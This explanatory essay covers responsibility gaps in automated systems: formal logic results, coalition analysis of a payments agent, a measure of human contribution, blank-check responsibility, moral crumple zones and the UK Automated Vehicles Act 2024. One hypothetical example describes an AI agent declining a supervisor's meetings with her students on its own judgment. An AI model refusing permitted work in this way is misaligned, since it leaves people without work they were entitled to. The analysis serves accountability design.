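A designer can check a procedure with three reviewers by hand, because they can vote in only eight ways. Thirty reviewers or automated checks, each with two options, can produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov studied whether a shortcut exists for procedures in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, and a compact formula describes the rules. They proved that checking for gaps is "Π3-complete" and checking for diffusion is "Π2-complete".

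The numbers count the alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" in the question. A procedure has no gaps if, for every way things can go wrong, there was someone with an action that would have worked for every later action by the others, so this question has three layers. Computer scientists have no fast general method even for questions with one layer, and they expect each further layer to make the worst cases harder. Checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is only Π2-complete, which makes it easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

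These results concern the worst case, so a long chain of approvals with simple rules may still be easy to analyse. Shi also found that the check is efficient once someone has written out the whole tree, although the tree can be enormous. A firm can avoid the problem by having so few parties decide on any one action that it can list every case.

### Being responsible for the gap

Someone may have created the conditions in which nobody could prevent a harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) develops an idea of Shi's to cover such cases. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and factory B sees what A does before deciding. If A dumps, the fish die and nobody is responsible for their deaths, because A could not have guaranteed their survival when B might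 have dumped its own waste, and B could no longer save them. But A could have avoided this gap in responsibility by holding back, since B would then have had the power to save the fish and would have been responsible if it killed them. A therefore has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

Jiang and Naumov also give the example of an academic conference committee. A member who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for that failure. If the chair assigned the paper to nobody, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for it. In the payments firm, the equivalent of the chair is whoever should have assigned someone to check new bank details.

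The same step can be repeated. If nobody could have avoided the gap, there is a second-order gap, and someone may have third-order responsibility for that. Jiang and Naumov proved that when *n* parties each act once, in turn, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, at least one of them is responsible at order *n* or lower. Checking whether a particular order is high enough gets harder as the order rises, because each step adds two more layers of "for every" and "there is".

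They recommend this approach over blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, because members of a group can each point to the others. It works well for the factories but less well for the reviewers. When Ruth and Sam both approve a forged invoice in the open vote, either could have avoided the gap by refusing, because someone would then have been responsible for any release. Both therefore have second-order responsibility, so responsibility is diffused again, one level up. The idea is also less convincing at higher orders of responsibility. Most people would accept that a chair who assigned no reviewer bears some responsibility, but it would be hard to discipline an employee for fourth-order responsibility.

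### The smallest sets of parties that can make it happen

A tree of the official procedure leaves out unofficial moves, such as an administrator changing the settings. *Who Can Make the Action Happen* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for finding which parties can make a specific action occur by any available route, including updates, overrides and the recovery of lost credentials. A minimal sufficient coalition is a set of parties who can bring about the action together but could not if any member dropped out.

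The method counts parties by who controls them. Two pieces of software that the same administrator can alter count as one party, even if a diagram shows them separately. A gateway that automatically passes whatever its settings allow is a fixed condition rather than a party, because it makes no choices.

Take a single payment of $20,000, twice the agent's daily limit, and leave the reviewers aside. As before, the finance manager decides the limit but only the administrator can enter it in the gateway. Suppose that the administrator can also reset the agent's login, and that the vendor can update the agent without asking, so that the vendor and the agent count as one party. The payment can then happen in these ways:

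1. The manager decides to raise the limit, the administrator enters the new figure and the agent sends the payment. This takes the manager, the administrator and the vendor's agent.
2. The administrator raises the limit without being asked and the agent sends the payment. This takes the administrator and the vendor's agent.
3. The administrator raises the limit, resets the agent's login and sends the payment in the agent's name. This takes only the administrator.

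The last step is to cross out every set that contains a smaller sufficient set. The official route drops out because the administrator and the agent can produce the outcome without the manager. Their set then drops out because the administrator can produce it alone. The administrator is therefore the only minimal sufficient coalition, and it does not include the manager, who has all the authority over spending. For a $2,400 payment within the existing limit, there are two such coalitions, the vendor alone (through the agent) and the administrator alone, and neither includes the manager.

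The list also lets the firm test a remedy before adopting it. If the firm takes away the administrator's power to reset the agent's login, the $20,000 payment needs both the administrator and the vendor's agent. If the gateway also accepts a new limit only after the manager confirms it on a separate device, the payment needs all three parties. But if the administrator can reset the manager's device when it is lost, the administrator can also supply the confirmation, and the payment no longer needs the manager. Wu and colleagues obtain the same result for a rule that two of three approvers must release a payment. If one party controls the recovery of all three approvers' credentials, that party can supply both approvals alone. In a model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needs five parties, and replacing a certificate reduces the number to three.

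These cases are worked examples, not tests of deployed systems, and the method's results depend on how complete and accurate the list of powers is. A forgotten maintenance account could add a route that nobody considered. The method also doesn't directly show who can stop an action. The administrator can block the agent's access to the gateway, which closes one route, but someone would have to check that no others are open.

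Wu and colleagues treat these coalitions as describing only capability. The vendor can make the $2,400 payment happen even though nobody there has heard of the supplier, and an administrator who mistypes a limit appears in the same coalition as one who steals. Membership also doesn't imply a duty. The firm should use the list to decide whose powers to reduce or to whom it must assign a duty, not to identify culprits.

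### How much of the decision is the reviewer's

The first two methods treat power as all or nothing, but a reviewer who can refuse every payment and almost never does has power mostly in theory. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, aim to measure how much a person contributes. They describe an earlier measure that gives each person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's action decisive. After a 2–1 vote each member of the majority scores 1, and after a 3–0 vote everyone scores ½. This measure fills the gaps in the secret ballot, but calculating it requires knowing how everyone voted, and a designer needs an average over cases that haven't happened yet.

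Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. In general, the human share of a decision is the entropy of the outcome that remains once one knows everything the automation measured, inferred and chose, divided by the total entropy of the outcome. If the automation gives advice and the person has the last word, the formula becomes:

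human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here Y is the system's advice, X is the person's choice, H(X) is the entropy of that choice, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once the advice is known. The share ranges from 0, when knowing the advice is enough to predict the choice perfectly, to 1, when knowing it doesn't help at all.

Suppose the agent recommends paying half of the invoices it refers to Tess and rejecting the other half, and she departs from its advice equally often in each direction. She then approves half of them herself, so H(X) is 1 bit. If she departs from the advice in 5% of cases, the remaining entropy is

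−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits,

and her share is about 29%. At 1% it falls to about 8%.

| Agent's advice | How often Tess departs from it | H(X), bits | H(X given Y), bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pay, half reject | 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Half pay, half reject | 5% | 1.000 | 0.286 | 29% |
| Half pay, half reject | 1% | 1.000 | 0.081 | 8% |
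| 98% pay, 2% reject | 1% | 0.192 | 0.081 | 42% |

The last row shows why shares should not be compared across different kinds of work. Tess departs from the advice no more often than in the row above, yet her share is five times as large. Out of 10,000 invoices, the agent recommends rejecting 200. She upholds 198 of those rejections and adds 98 of her own, so she accounts for about a third of all the rejections. If reviewers were required to have a share of at least 30%, she would meet the requirement in one department but not in another.

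The first row has a more basic problem: the measure records how far the reviewer's choice is independent of the agent's advice, whether or not the choice is any good. A reviewer who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. A diligent reviewer who investigated every invoice and found that the agent was right would have a share close to 0, and one who always did the opposite of what the agent recommended would have a share of 0.

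Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator, who has some separate information. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the system is. They found that the operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator can tell targets from other objects compared with the system. In their numerical example, the share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good at this as the operator, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. The share is larger if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious mistakes are, because the operator then has reason to rely less on the system's advice.

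Whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it made no difference in the model, although the model ignores time pressure, which could matter a great deal in practice. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That is too strong as a general verdict, since a small share can include the few decisions that matter most. Entropy doesn't account for the stakes, so rejecting a $6,000 forgery counts the same as rejecting a duplicate bill for stationery. But they are right that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee a meaningful contribution. Douer and Meyer find that people contribute most when they add something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information.

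The share is an average, so it can't determine who is responsible for a particular loss. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out that a single event doesn't provide the probabilities the formula needs, and they propose two other measures for such cases. One compares how much the person's own information and the system's information shaped the person's assessment of the situation. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best action available, given what the person knew at the time. By that measure, a reviewer who approves a flawless forgery may have acted entirely reasonably.

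Neither version of the model considers intention, and both keep a person's assigned duties separate from their causal contribution. A firm can make Tess fully answerable for payments to which her causal contribution is 8%. The calculation would show this mismatch, but not whether the firm should reduce her duties or increase her influence.

### Testing one reviewer by all three methods

Suppose the firm chooses the procedure in which Tess decides after seeing the agent's recommendation. According to the tree, she alone is responsible for every payment above $5,000, and there are no gaps in responsibility. The coalition analysis is less reassuring, because an administrator who can raise the $5,000 threshold can let larger payments go through without her. And if she departs from the agent's advice in 1% of evenly split cases, her share of the decisions she makes is about 8%.

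These answers are compatible, and each suggests a different change. Tess can refuse any payment that reaches her, so the firm can reasonably ask her to explain an approval. It should stop the administrator from changing the threshold on their own, or make someone other than Tess answer for payments that bypass her. To increase her contribution, it could give her the supplier's telephone number from an independent record and time to call. Ordering her to disagree more often would raise her share without catching more forgeries.

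## Whether anyone can accept responsibility in advance

Someone may have agreed beforehand to answer for a harm even if nobody could have prevented it. Parents make this kind of promise when they guarantee a child's mortgage, and arguably so does anyone who takes command of a ship. A person can agree to explain a loss, pay for it or take the blame for it, but the agreement doesn't work equally well for all three.

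### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that a president or general accept responsibility in advance for everything an army's autonomous weapons do. They accept most of Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for killings by such a weapon, but they think it overlooks the possibility that someone could volunteer to be responsible. They call this commitment a blank check because it settles who will be responsible before anyone knows what the weapons will do.

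The officer must be senior enough and must know that the weapons make their own decisions. The agreement must also be voluntary, and if someone forces the officer to sign, that person is arguably responsible instead. Accepting responsibility is nevertheless a condition of holding the post, and the officer gets the prestige of the post in return. Champagne and Tonkens would even give the officer credit for anything admirable the weapons do.

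A signature seems a weak connection between a general and a killing that the general neither ordered nor foresaw. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people often create connections by agreement. For example, the word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way. Scapegoating also connects a person to a harm merely by decision, and they think it becomes fair once the person gives informed consent. They compare the general to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' misconduct as part of the job, even when no clear chain of causes leads back to her.

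The comparison with a captain is less helpful than it looks because a captain has power over the officers' conduct as well as responsibility for it. A captain can train them, set their watches and relieve one who drinks. Champagne and Tonkens want whoever signs the blank check to be responsible for the weapon even if nothing limits what it may do.

The practical argument from Champagne and Tonkens is stronger. An officer who expects to be punished for any atrocities a weapon causes has a good reason to prevent them, and if nobody will accept that responsibility, the army should not deploy the weapon. One objection is that the army could punish one signatory after each massacre and then recruit another. They answer that people learn from such disasters, so volunteers would become scarcer. That may be true of generals, but a firm that wants a junior manager's signature can probably always find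 someone who needs the job enough to sign.

### Whether agreement can create blame

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that consent cannot make a person blameworthy. To blame people is to treat them as having done something harmful or wrong without a justification or an excuse. A commander who deployed a weapon for good reasons and took every precaution is not at fault if it then kills prisoners, and so does not deserve blame, even after signing an agreement to accept it. If the commander was careless, blame is appropriate, but it would have been appropriate without the agreement. Kiener compares agreeing to be blamed to declaring oneself worthy of hatred, which gives nobody a reason to hate the speaker. He thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender.

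Courts do sometimes convict people who were not at fault, under rules of strict liability. Kiener doubts that this justifies the proposal. Most strict liability offences are minor and carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on those who gain most from a dangerous activity. Neither is true of a commander whose weapon commits a war crime. The underlying objection to strict liability is that it imposes a serious burden on people who have little control over whether they incur it. A commander who can decline the post has some control, but can use it only once, without knowing what the weapons will do. Kiener argues that giving commanders more discretion would make the burden fairer, but that some would then decline it and the gap would reopen. This second argument is weaker, because Champagne and Tonkens would keep a weapon out of use whenever nobody accepted responsibility for it,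 so a refusal would cancel the mission and leave no gap.

Champagne and Tonkens's reply, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), extends the blank check, in which someone volunteers in advance to answer for any harm, to all autonomous robots and compares it with four alternatives. A community can pretend that the robot itself is guilty. It can blame someone without their consent, either before the harm (which they call framing) or afterwards (scapegoating), or it can let someone volunteer once the harm has happened (martyrdom). They argue that only the blank check is both voluntary and early enough to deter anyone.

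Champagne and Tonkens also answer the point about fault. The person who vouches for a robot is the one who switches it on, and the robot would have done nothing otherwise. That person knows the robot may do harm, though not what harm. They think this "indirect fault" is enough for blame when there is no other kind of fault.

This changes the proposal. In the original version, the officer might have no causal connection to the killing apart from the agreement. Now the officer's fault is switching on something dangerous, and Kiener's dilemma applies to that act too. Either switching it on was a reasonable risk and the officer is not to blame, or it was reckless and the officer is to blame with or without a signature. The signature is still useful as evidence, because it shows that the officer knew there was a risk and identifies one person among the many who helped to build and run the machine.

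A signature may not show that the person knew much about what they were accepting. Champagne and Tonkens accept that the signatory may have to answer for kinds of harm that nobody has yet thought of, and it is hard to call consent to such harms informed. They also treat the duties that come with a job as accepted by whoever holds it, while criticising arrangements in which people are "voluntold". A finance manager who finds a new clause about AI agents in a revised job description is somewhere between accepting a duty and being voluntold.

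### Agreeing to answer

Kiener proposes that people can instead make themselves answerable for what an AI system does. They would then owe an explanation to those with a right to ask for one, and might also have to apologise, look after the people harmed and prevent a repetition. An act of will can plausibly create such obligations, as it does in a promise. Kiener borrows the philosopher David Owens's idea that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in a right to an explanation, which they can insist on or give up. But wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create one, so somebody has to take it on.

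Kiener argues that only people involved in developing or using the system can accept responsibility in advance, because an offer from a stranger would mean little to the victims and might even insult them. The offer means more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more important their contribution was. Kiener also allows people to make the offer after the harm, which Champagne and Tonkens reject as martyrdom. They point out that a celebrity cannot ask to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur, but Kiener's restriction already excludes the celebrity. Their better objection is that nobody may come forward after the harm or have taken more care before it.

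In the firm with the payments agent, the finance manager could promise to explain any bad payment to the supplier and to start recovering the money within a day. The manager would then be obliged to do both even if the forgery was undetectable. The firm could promise its suppliers that it would bear the loss, much as a guarantor does. But neither could agree to deserve blame for a forgery that nobody could have spotted.

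### Duties that settle the matter beforehand

People are often answerable for a harm without having volunteered to be. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. All drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, so this driver owes the family an answer, though he may be able to say little more than that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault. The driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

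Kiener argues that when prevention fails, the reason to prevent something persists as a reason to do the next best thing, which after a death includes facing the family's questions. Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident shows nothing about his judgment. Kiener's view is more convincing, since a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck and drove on would clearly be doing something wrong.

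Kiener is also one of the four philosophers and social scientists who wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), which applies the idea to AI agents. The paper describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't review each one without losing the benefit of having an agent, so she sets out what it should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She periodically reads the record of its actions and revises her instructions.

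Suppose a supervisor's agent declines several meetings in one week, each for a good reason, and most of them turn out to be with her students. She neither foresaw nor controlled any of the refusals, so on the usual argument for a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. The paper instead adopts the legal philosopher R.A. Duff's view that what people must answer for afterwards depends on the duties they had before. She had a duty to her students as their supervisor, so a neglected student can ask whether her instructions protected that duty and whether she checked the record often enough.

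If the instructions and checks were reasonable, she owes the student an account but deserves no blame. If she left out something her role required, or skipped the checks, she may well be at fault. If the software could not take in reasonable instructions or did not follow them, the provider has to answer for the harm. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, because holding one answerable does not reduce what the other owes.

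*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defends this against Shoemaker by arguing that the researcher had no chance to stop the particular refusal, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against refusals of that kind. This is the strongest part of the account, and it also limits who can hold such a duty, because someone who can't rewrite the instructions, read the records or delay the launch never had the earlier chance. The paper accepts a version of this conclusion when it says that organisations should put off deploying high-risk software that doesn't let the overseer rewrite the instructions and read the records.

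The paper also acknowledges that instructions and inspection records can end up being done only for show. A bigger limitation for companies is that it covers only a single human principal, and excludes cases where several people share oversight or the principal is an institution. The payments firm is outside its scope for both reasons, because it is an institution and its finance manager and administrator share oversight.

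### Whether a sanction would reach anyone

A duty to answer is worth little to an unpaid supplier if nobody can enforce anything against the party that has it. Mingdong He, also writing in September 2026, therefore starts from the sanction. On He's account, responsibility is real only where there is something to take away. Otherwise it is nominal, "a declaration, not a liability". (Champagne and Tonkens report that two other philosophers, Taddeo and Blanchard, make much the same complaint about the blank check.)

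A responsibility anchor has to meet four requirements. Identity means the party under sanction is the party that acted, and remains so over time. Stake means the sanction takes away something the party needs to act. Enforceability means someone can impose the sanction in practice, and non-avoidability means the party can't escape it. Because stake is defined by dependence, it does not require feelings, which avoids Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer. An auditor can check whether an agent needs a particular licence or account to operate, even if it is unsettled whether the agent is conscious.

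Suppose the payments firm could name its finance manager, set up a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank to run the agent, or register the agent itself.

| Requirement | Finance manager | Subsidiary with $5,000 | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Met for the manager's own grant and checks, but the agent made the payment | Met until the group moves the agent to a new company | Copies of a model are interchangeable, so a register has to identify one running system |
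| Stake | High: salary, career and reputation | Low if the group can trade through another company; higher if the subsidiary holds the only licence | None of its own, unless it needs a licence or account to make payments |
| Enforceability | The firm can discipline the manager, but a salary won't cover a large loss | A court can order payment but collect only $5,000 | A regulator or bank can suspend the account if there is no other route to payment |
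| Non-avoidability | Resigning ends the firm's power to discipline, though a damaged reputation remains | The group can wind the company up | The operator can start a new copy under another name unless the register prevents it |

The subsidiary's responsibility is almost entirely nominal. If it owes suppliers $2 million, they can recover only 0.25% of it. He treats anchoring as a matter of degree, so on this account the firm could strengthen it with more capital, insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

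For AI systems, He proposes attaching identity to a registry record and an authorised operating unit rather than to the model's weights, which are easy to copy. With a licence and an account, the registered system would have something to lose without becoming a legal person. Victims might well benefit from such an account. But the test of dependence is too broad. A parking meter that stops working when its software licence expires also depends on that licence, and nobody thinks that cancelling the licence punishes the meter. Suspending the payments agent would mainly hurt the firm, which would have to pay its invoices by hand and could decide to be more careful.

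The employee meets the requirements best overall, which is worrying because none of them requires that the party could have prevented the harm. The identity requirement comes closest, since a strict reading would exclude a manager who merely held a title. The other three favour whoever is easiest to hurt, and an employee can easily be hurt through the loss of a salary or reputation.

### The nearest human

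In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied several high-profile accidents and their news coverage, and found a pattern of responsibility falling on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

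One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame went to them. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

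*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about Elish's work, puts the safety driver of a self-driving Uber in the same position. In 2018 the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show at the time. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. No prosecutor charged Uber, although federal investigators found that its software failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian and that the company supervised its safety drivers poorly.

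Some of the people in these cases were at fault. Vasquez was watching a screen instead of the road, and the pilots made a basic error. But a person at fault can still take more of the blame than their control justifies, and that leaves less pressure to fix the panel, the training or the software. Uber had given Vasquez the job of watching a machine that people rarely have to correct, which people do badly.

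This is the most serious objection to accepting responsibility in advance. Vasquez had voluntarily taken a job whose purpose was to watch the road. Consent didn't prevent the safety driver from becoming a crumple zone, and a signed acceptance would have made it even easier to treat the crash as one person's failure. Champagne and Tonkens can reply that they had in mind presidents and generals, who decide whether to use the weapons at all. The reply is fair, but it means that the blank check depends on the signatory's power as well as on consent.

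### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that the person nearest the system remains exposed to blame even when others are plainly at fault. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two online studies with 780 participants in total. All of them read about a hospital where an AI triage system misclassifies a patient, who then dies a preventable death. They rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

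In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions. In one, the system needed a human to authorise its decisions ("in the loop"). In another, a human stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop"). In the third, the hospital had given up control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Ratings of Astra were practically the same in all three versions. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed little between the first two versions, but ratings in both differed clearly from those in the third.

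The difference was largest for the nurse, with average ratings more than 1.39 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*). If ratings follow a bell curve, the higher group's average would exceed about 92% of the lower group's ratings. For the IT staff and the board, *d* was above 0.73, which corresponds to about 77%.

These results suggest that a firm would not protect reviewers much by moving them from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The public would probably hold them about as responsible as before, although they may have much less chance of catching a mistake.

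The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the system was controlled. In half of the stories, the system responded to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its capabilities, limits and likely effects. In the other half, it failed these requirements. People held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system was badly controlled, but this had no detectable effect on their ratings of the nurse (*p* > .735).

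The shift towards the board was also small by the usual conventions, although *In the loop, out of sync* calls the effect pronounced. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was .034 for the board and .021 for the IT staff. The participants were also judging a short story and had nothing at stake. A jury that hears weeks of evidence about staffing and software might judge the nurse differently. Colleagues and newspaper readers, who hear about an accident in a few sentences, are probably more like the participants.

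### Moving responsibility away from the operator

The most direct remedy is to make people answer only for what they control. Kiener cites an account of autonomous weapons by Marcus Schulzke, who holds commanders responsible for giving a weapon inadequate rules of engagement or failing to ensure that it is safe to use. A commander can change these things, but may not be able to change the weapon's choice of a particular target. By the same reasoning, the triage nurse should answer for ignoring a warning that left time to act, but not for a misclassification that nobody in the nurse's position could have seen. The hospital would have to write this distinction down before an accident, because the experiments suggest that people won't draw it for themselves afterwards.

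An employer can also indemnify its operators by promising to pay their legal costs and any damages they owe. Some laws on self-driving cars go further and give the user immunity. In He's terms, an indemnity moves the financial stake from the employee to the firm, which can afford it and has more power to improve the system. It can't remove disgrace, a criminal record or the loss of a professional licence. A promise to cover everything would also weaken the reason to be careful, so a firm would sensibly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and recklessness.

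A third possibility is to place responsibility with senior people. Champagne and Tonkens report that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a manager at a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour. Senior people control budgets, staffing and the decision to deploy. But they know less about daily operations, and a director who signs for every payment is no more likely to notice a forged invoice than a junior clerk who never sees it.

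The payments firm could therefore ask its board to accept responsibility for the decision to let an agent pay invoices that nobody has read. The finance manager would answer for the daily limit and the checks on new bank details, but only if the firm first provides a way to stop the agent without telephoning the administrator. The firm would bear any loss.

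## Naming the responsible party in law

A firm can decide who is responsible for its agent, but it may name nobody, and its choice doesn't bind the people the agent harms. A legislature can prohibit a system from operating until some party has taken on duties for it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this in unusual detail for self-driving vehicles, although most of the scheme is not yet in force. The European Union's AI Act and a recent Californian statute cover far more kinds of AI, but they identify the responsible party only by description, so a regulator or court may have to work out afterwards who fits it.

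### The self-driving test

Under the British Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was not autonomous in this sense, because the company had assigned a safety driver to watch the road. A vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally.

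The vehicle must reach "an acceptably safe standard" and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State for Transport must define what is acceptable in a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

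A vehicle passes or fails for particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass on a dry motorway and fail in a city in snow.

### Authorisation and the self-driving entity

Passing the test has no legal effect until the minister authorises the vehicle, either individually or as one of a type. The government's Vehicle Certification Agency will handle authorisations, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. Each authorisation must identify the features that drive the car, how to switch each one on and off, where it may operate, and whether it needs a person on board who could take over. It must also be clear at any moment which feature is on. The moment responsibility passes from the person to a company therefore depends on a switch that officials have described in advance.

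Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to carry out its duties. The Act doesn't require it to be the manufacturer, so a software developer could apply.

The minister must keep a public register that records the entity for each authorisation, and an authorisation takes effect only once it is in the register. This is much stronger than the payments firm's internal list of agents and owners, because a car with no entry has no legal status as a self-driving car, whereas the firm's agent can pay invoices even if the list is inaccurate.

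A company that writes the driving software has power over how the car behaves, whereas one that only imported the car might have money and a good reputation but depend on a foreign manufacturer for every correction. The competence requirement should exclude such an importer, though this will largely depend on how strictly the regulations define competence.

The duty has to continue after authorisation because tests beforehand can't settle whether a car is safe. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) found that the EU's equivalent approval rules never resolve the uncertainties during approval. Regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, which in Eriksson's view makes the public subjects of an experiment. Britain's scheme has the same feature, since the minister must monitor authorised vehicles and report on them every year. But it at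 least establishes which company has to change the car when the monitoring finds a fault.

### The nominated manager

Regulators will depend heavily on what companies tell them, so the Act lets the minister require each company to nominate an individual, often called the nominated manager. This person is responsible for the information the company provides, but not for the driving.

If the company gives false or misleading information that bears on safety, or fails to provide required safety information, the nominated individual commits the same offence and faces up to five years in prison. The company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, but this does not protect the individual, who must prove the same about their own conduct. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident,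 and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. This more serious offence applies to anyone who has committed the lesser one, so it seems to cover the nominated individual as well.

The nominated individual must consent to the role, but the Act doesn't require the company to give that person access to test results or the authority to correct a report. A junior employee's consent could be as valid as a director's. Unless the regulations add such powers, this is the role in the scheme most likely to become a moral crumple zone. Senior managers commit the offence only if they consent to it or connive in it, so a director who never asks what the company is reporting may face less legal risk than the person who signs the reports.

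### The operator of a vehicle with nobody in charge

Some features will let a car travel empty, or with passengers who have no means of driving it. These journeys need a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and must meet the same standards of repute, finance and competence as the entity. If a car misjudges a junction and then blocks a fire engine there, the entity is responsible for the misjudgment, and the operator is responsible for noticing the blockage and getting the car moved.

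The distinction will sometimes be hard to draw, because a car that freezes in front of a fire engine has also driven badly. The Department for Transport expects some organisations to be both entity and operator, which would prevent the two from blaming each other. It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Users have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the vehicle was being used in this way.

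### Sanctions without a guilty driver

A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The definition assumes that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so an infraction never depends on intent.

An infraction is enough for the minister to act against the entity, without showing that anyone at the company was careless. Suppose a car runs a red light and a cyclist swerves into a kerb. The minister can issue:

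- a compliance notice, which requires the entity to make similar infractions less likely, for instance by correcting the software;
- a redress notice, which can require it to compensate the cyclist, who may recover the money as a civil debt;
- a monetary penalty, up to a maximum that regulations will set and may link to turnover.

The entity is exempt from all of these if the infraction resulted wholly from the operator breaking its own rules. The entity can respond before the minister issues a notice and appeal to a tribunal afterwards.

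The minister can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and in urgent cases can suspend it before hearing from the company. This is probably the most effective sanction, since a company that sells self-driving cars can't do business without authorised ones. In He's terms, the company has a stake it can't easily avoid losing.

The scheme doesn't hold anyone criminally responsible for the driving itself. If a car kills a pedestrian by a manoeuvre that would count as dangerous driving by a human, the person inside is immune and the entity faces civil sanctions, unless someone has also lied to the regulator or broken some other criminal law. Relatives who want someone convicted of the killing may be disappointed. Parliament has in effect accepted Danaher's retribution gap in exchange for a company that has to pay and correct the fault.

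Compensation for serious injuries will usually come from insurance. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for damage that an insured car causes while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to wait for a dispute over fault to be settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### When the user is immune

Sections 46 to 49 concern the user-in-charge, who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature drives. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of signals and lights. The immunity also covers penalty charges, and it continues for a short time after the person takes the wheel if the car had already created the problem and the person then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

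The user-in-charge is still the driver for every other purpose. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can't rely on it. Someone who switches the feature on when the car is obviously dangerous, for example because a tyre is badly damaged, would commit a new offence. A person who climbs into the back seat is still the driver in law but loses the immunity for what the car does next.

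There are four exceptions to the immunity:

1. The car has asked the user to take over, and the time for doing so has run out.
2. The car has stopped somewhere illegal and the user has chosen to walk away from it.
3. The car has entered a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
4. The user has deliberately interfered with the equipment so that the feature operates outside its authorised places and conditions, or knows that someone else has.

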